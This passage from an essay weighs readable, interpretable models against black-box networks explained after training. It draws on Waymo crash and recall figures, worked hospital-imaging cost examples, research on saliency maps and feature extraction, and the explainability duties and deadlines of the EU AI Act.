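No one could have predicted this from the 82% figure because, as Clubic notes, it covers only city streets. Even an average that included freeways would barely have changed. If the 841 avoided crashes are 82% of what human drivers would have had, the human total is about 1,026 and Waymo's is about 185. Ten extra injury crashes in construction zones would have lowered Waymo's advantage only from 82% to 81%. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that aggregate safety figures can understate unusual cases. Bryan Reimer of MIT pointed out to Sataua that Waymo's software also keeps changing, so versions no longer in use drove some of the miles.

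Supporters of testing can reply that oversight worked. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, and regulators stopped the freeway service based on how the cars behaved, without needing to read any software. A better test would have covered construction zones specifically.

Supporters of readable models can point out that the fault came back after Waymo had tried to fix it. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a similar problem, in which Waymo cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed the remedy. D is supposed to reduce the cost of failed repairs.

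Whether readability would have helped depends on where the fault was. If the perception system had detected the cones but the planner had ignored them, a concept layer like CW-Net's might have shown the mismatch, as it helped to do with the cyclist. If the perception system had missed the closure, the concept layer would have wrongly shown the road as open.

### Explaining the finished network instead

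A team can also build the most accurate network possible and pay to explain it afterwards. This avoids E, because explaining a network doesn't change it.

In the hospital example, again with invented numbers, suppose post-hoc work exposes hidden faults half as often as a readable model would (2.5% instead of 5%), saves $15,000 in debugging and costs $40,000. Its net benefit is $250,000 + $15,000 − $40,000 = $225,000. The readable model's net benefit is $150,000, so post-hoc work is the better investment even though it exposes fewer faults. If the readable model lost no accuracy, its net benefit would rise to $400,000, making it the better investment. A team should therefore measure the accuracy loss on its own task before choosing.

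The weak point is the assumption that post-hoc methods work half as well. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a study in which saliency maps consistently did worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays. Either the maps misrepresented the networks or the networks were using the wrong regions, and a doctor looking at a map couldn't tell which. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, reports that post-hoc explanations are still unstable, inconsistent with one another and limited in faithfulness.

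*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a network's reasoning. An approximate explanation may still help doctors anticipate how the system behaves and justify their decisions. This is plausible for routine use, but an approximation is less useful for investigating a missed tumour, because it may fail in that particular case.

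Research on the internals of trained networks had gone well beyond saliency maps by late 2026. Researchers could extract a network's features, or change its input and measure the effect, to find specific faults, including some that nobody had thought to test for.

These methods could not yet fully explain a large network. The features that Colin and colleagues extracted from vision transformers captured only part of the networks' information, and people still had to work out what each one meant. An engineer who finds a feature that responds to watermarks has found a real fault, but the network may still have such a fault if the search turns up nothing. Most clear-box designs have a weaker form of the same problem in their backbones.

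Many teams invest in neither. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found that only 18.8% of studies included any kind of explanation, usually Grad-CAM. The models in those studies were no less accurate at outlining tumours. Grad-CAM leaves the network unchanged, so this result is weak evidence about clear-box models, though the review presents it as a sign that explainability needn't reduce performance.

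### What the law requires

Current law mostly requires less than a readable model. If it required one, A would be very large and the rest of the calculation would hardly matter.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation comes closest to requiring interpretable models for decisions about individuals. Rudin observed in 2019 that it requires an explanation of certain automated decisions, but not an interpretable model. She found it unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate or faithful.

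The EU's AI Act regulates systems it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices. Their makers must design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. Makers must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and limitations, and must make human oversight possible. A clear-box model could make these duties easier to meet, but the Act doesn't require that people be able to follow the model's computation.

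None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to fixed dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as recruitment, credit, biometrics and law enforcement.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts.

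The transparency rules that took effect in August 2026 cover other matters, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot and labelling deepfakes.

The delay gives standards bodies time to write the detailed requirements. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that regulators will presume that a company following the published standards complies with the corresponding duties. So a hospital supplier starting a project now can't know whether a heatmap and a table of error rates will be enough. That uncertainty is a reason to keep the option of a readable system open, but we can't yet use it to estimate A.

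The EU's AI Act affects cars indirectly, although Bellone and colleagues describe it as setting clear explainability requirements that extend to automated driving. Vehicles remain under the EU's separate approval rules, and lawmakers must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they revise those rules. The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles rely on safety documentation, audits of the manufacturer, and tests on tracks and roads. This resembles a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A readable planner could strengthen that argument, but a manufacturer can also make it with test results.

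California's 2026 order also requires demonstrated performance. Its restrictions on Waymo will last until the company can show that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Babic and colleagues note that by 2021, a substantial proportion of the AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved used black-box models. A company that pays for readability mainly to get a product approved may therefore not yet gain any advantage with regulators.

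### Adding readability later

A team can start with a black box and make it more interpretable later, either by adding a concept layer to a finished planner, as with CW-Net, or by converting a trained network through B-cosification. The backbone's features will still be hard to interpret.

Expected cost favours waiting when a project may never leave the laboratory. Suppose a research group's prototype has a 10% chance of becoming a product, and making it readable at that point would cost $20,000. The expected cost of waiting is $2,000, compared with $12,000 for making it readable now.

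For the hospital product, the important deadline is the day doctors begin to rely on it. The company could first train an opaque network, run it silently alongside radiologists and measure how much accuracy a converted version loses. If it converts the network before launch, it can still catch a hidden fault before any patient is harmed. It would save less on debugging, though, because it would have spent the development period on a model nobody could read.

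Converting a network after launch is less attractive because the result is a new network, and the company would have to repeat its tests. European law may also discourage conversion. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates generally come under the AI Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If regulators counted a conversion as such a change, a company that converted the network in an old medical device after August 2028 would take on duties it could have avoided by leaving the network opaque.

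Some preparations are much cheaper at the start. A radiologist who is already labelling scans as "pneumonia" or "healthy" can record the visible signs at the same time. A company that decides two years later that it wants those signs recorded has to pay someone to read every scan again. Engineers can also keep perception and planning in separate modules, which allowed Motional's investigators to trace the cyclist fault. Both steps make a clear-box model cheaper to build later without committing the team to one.
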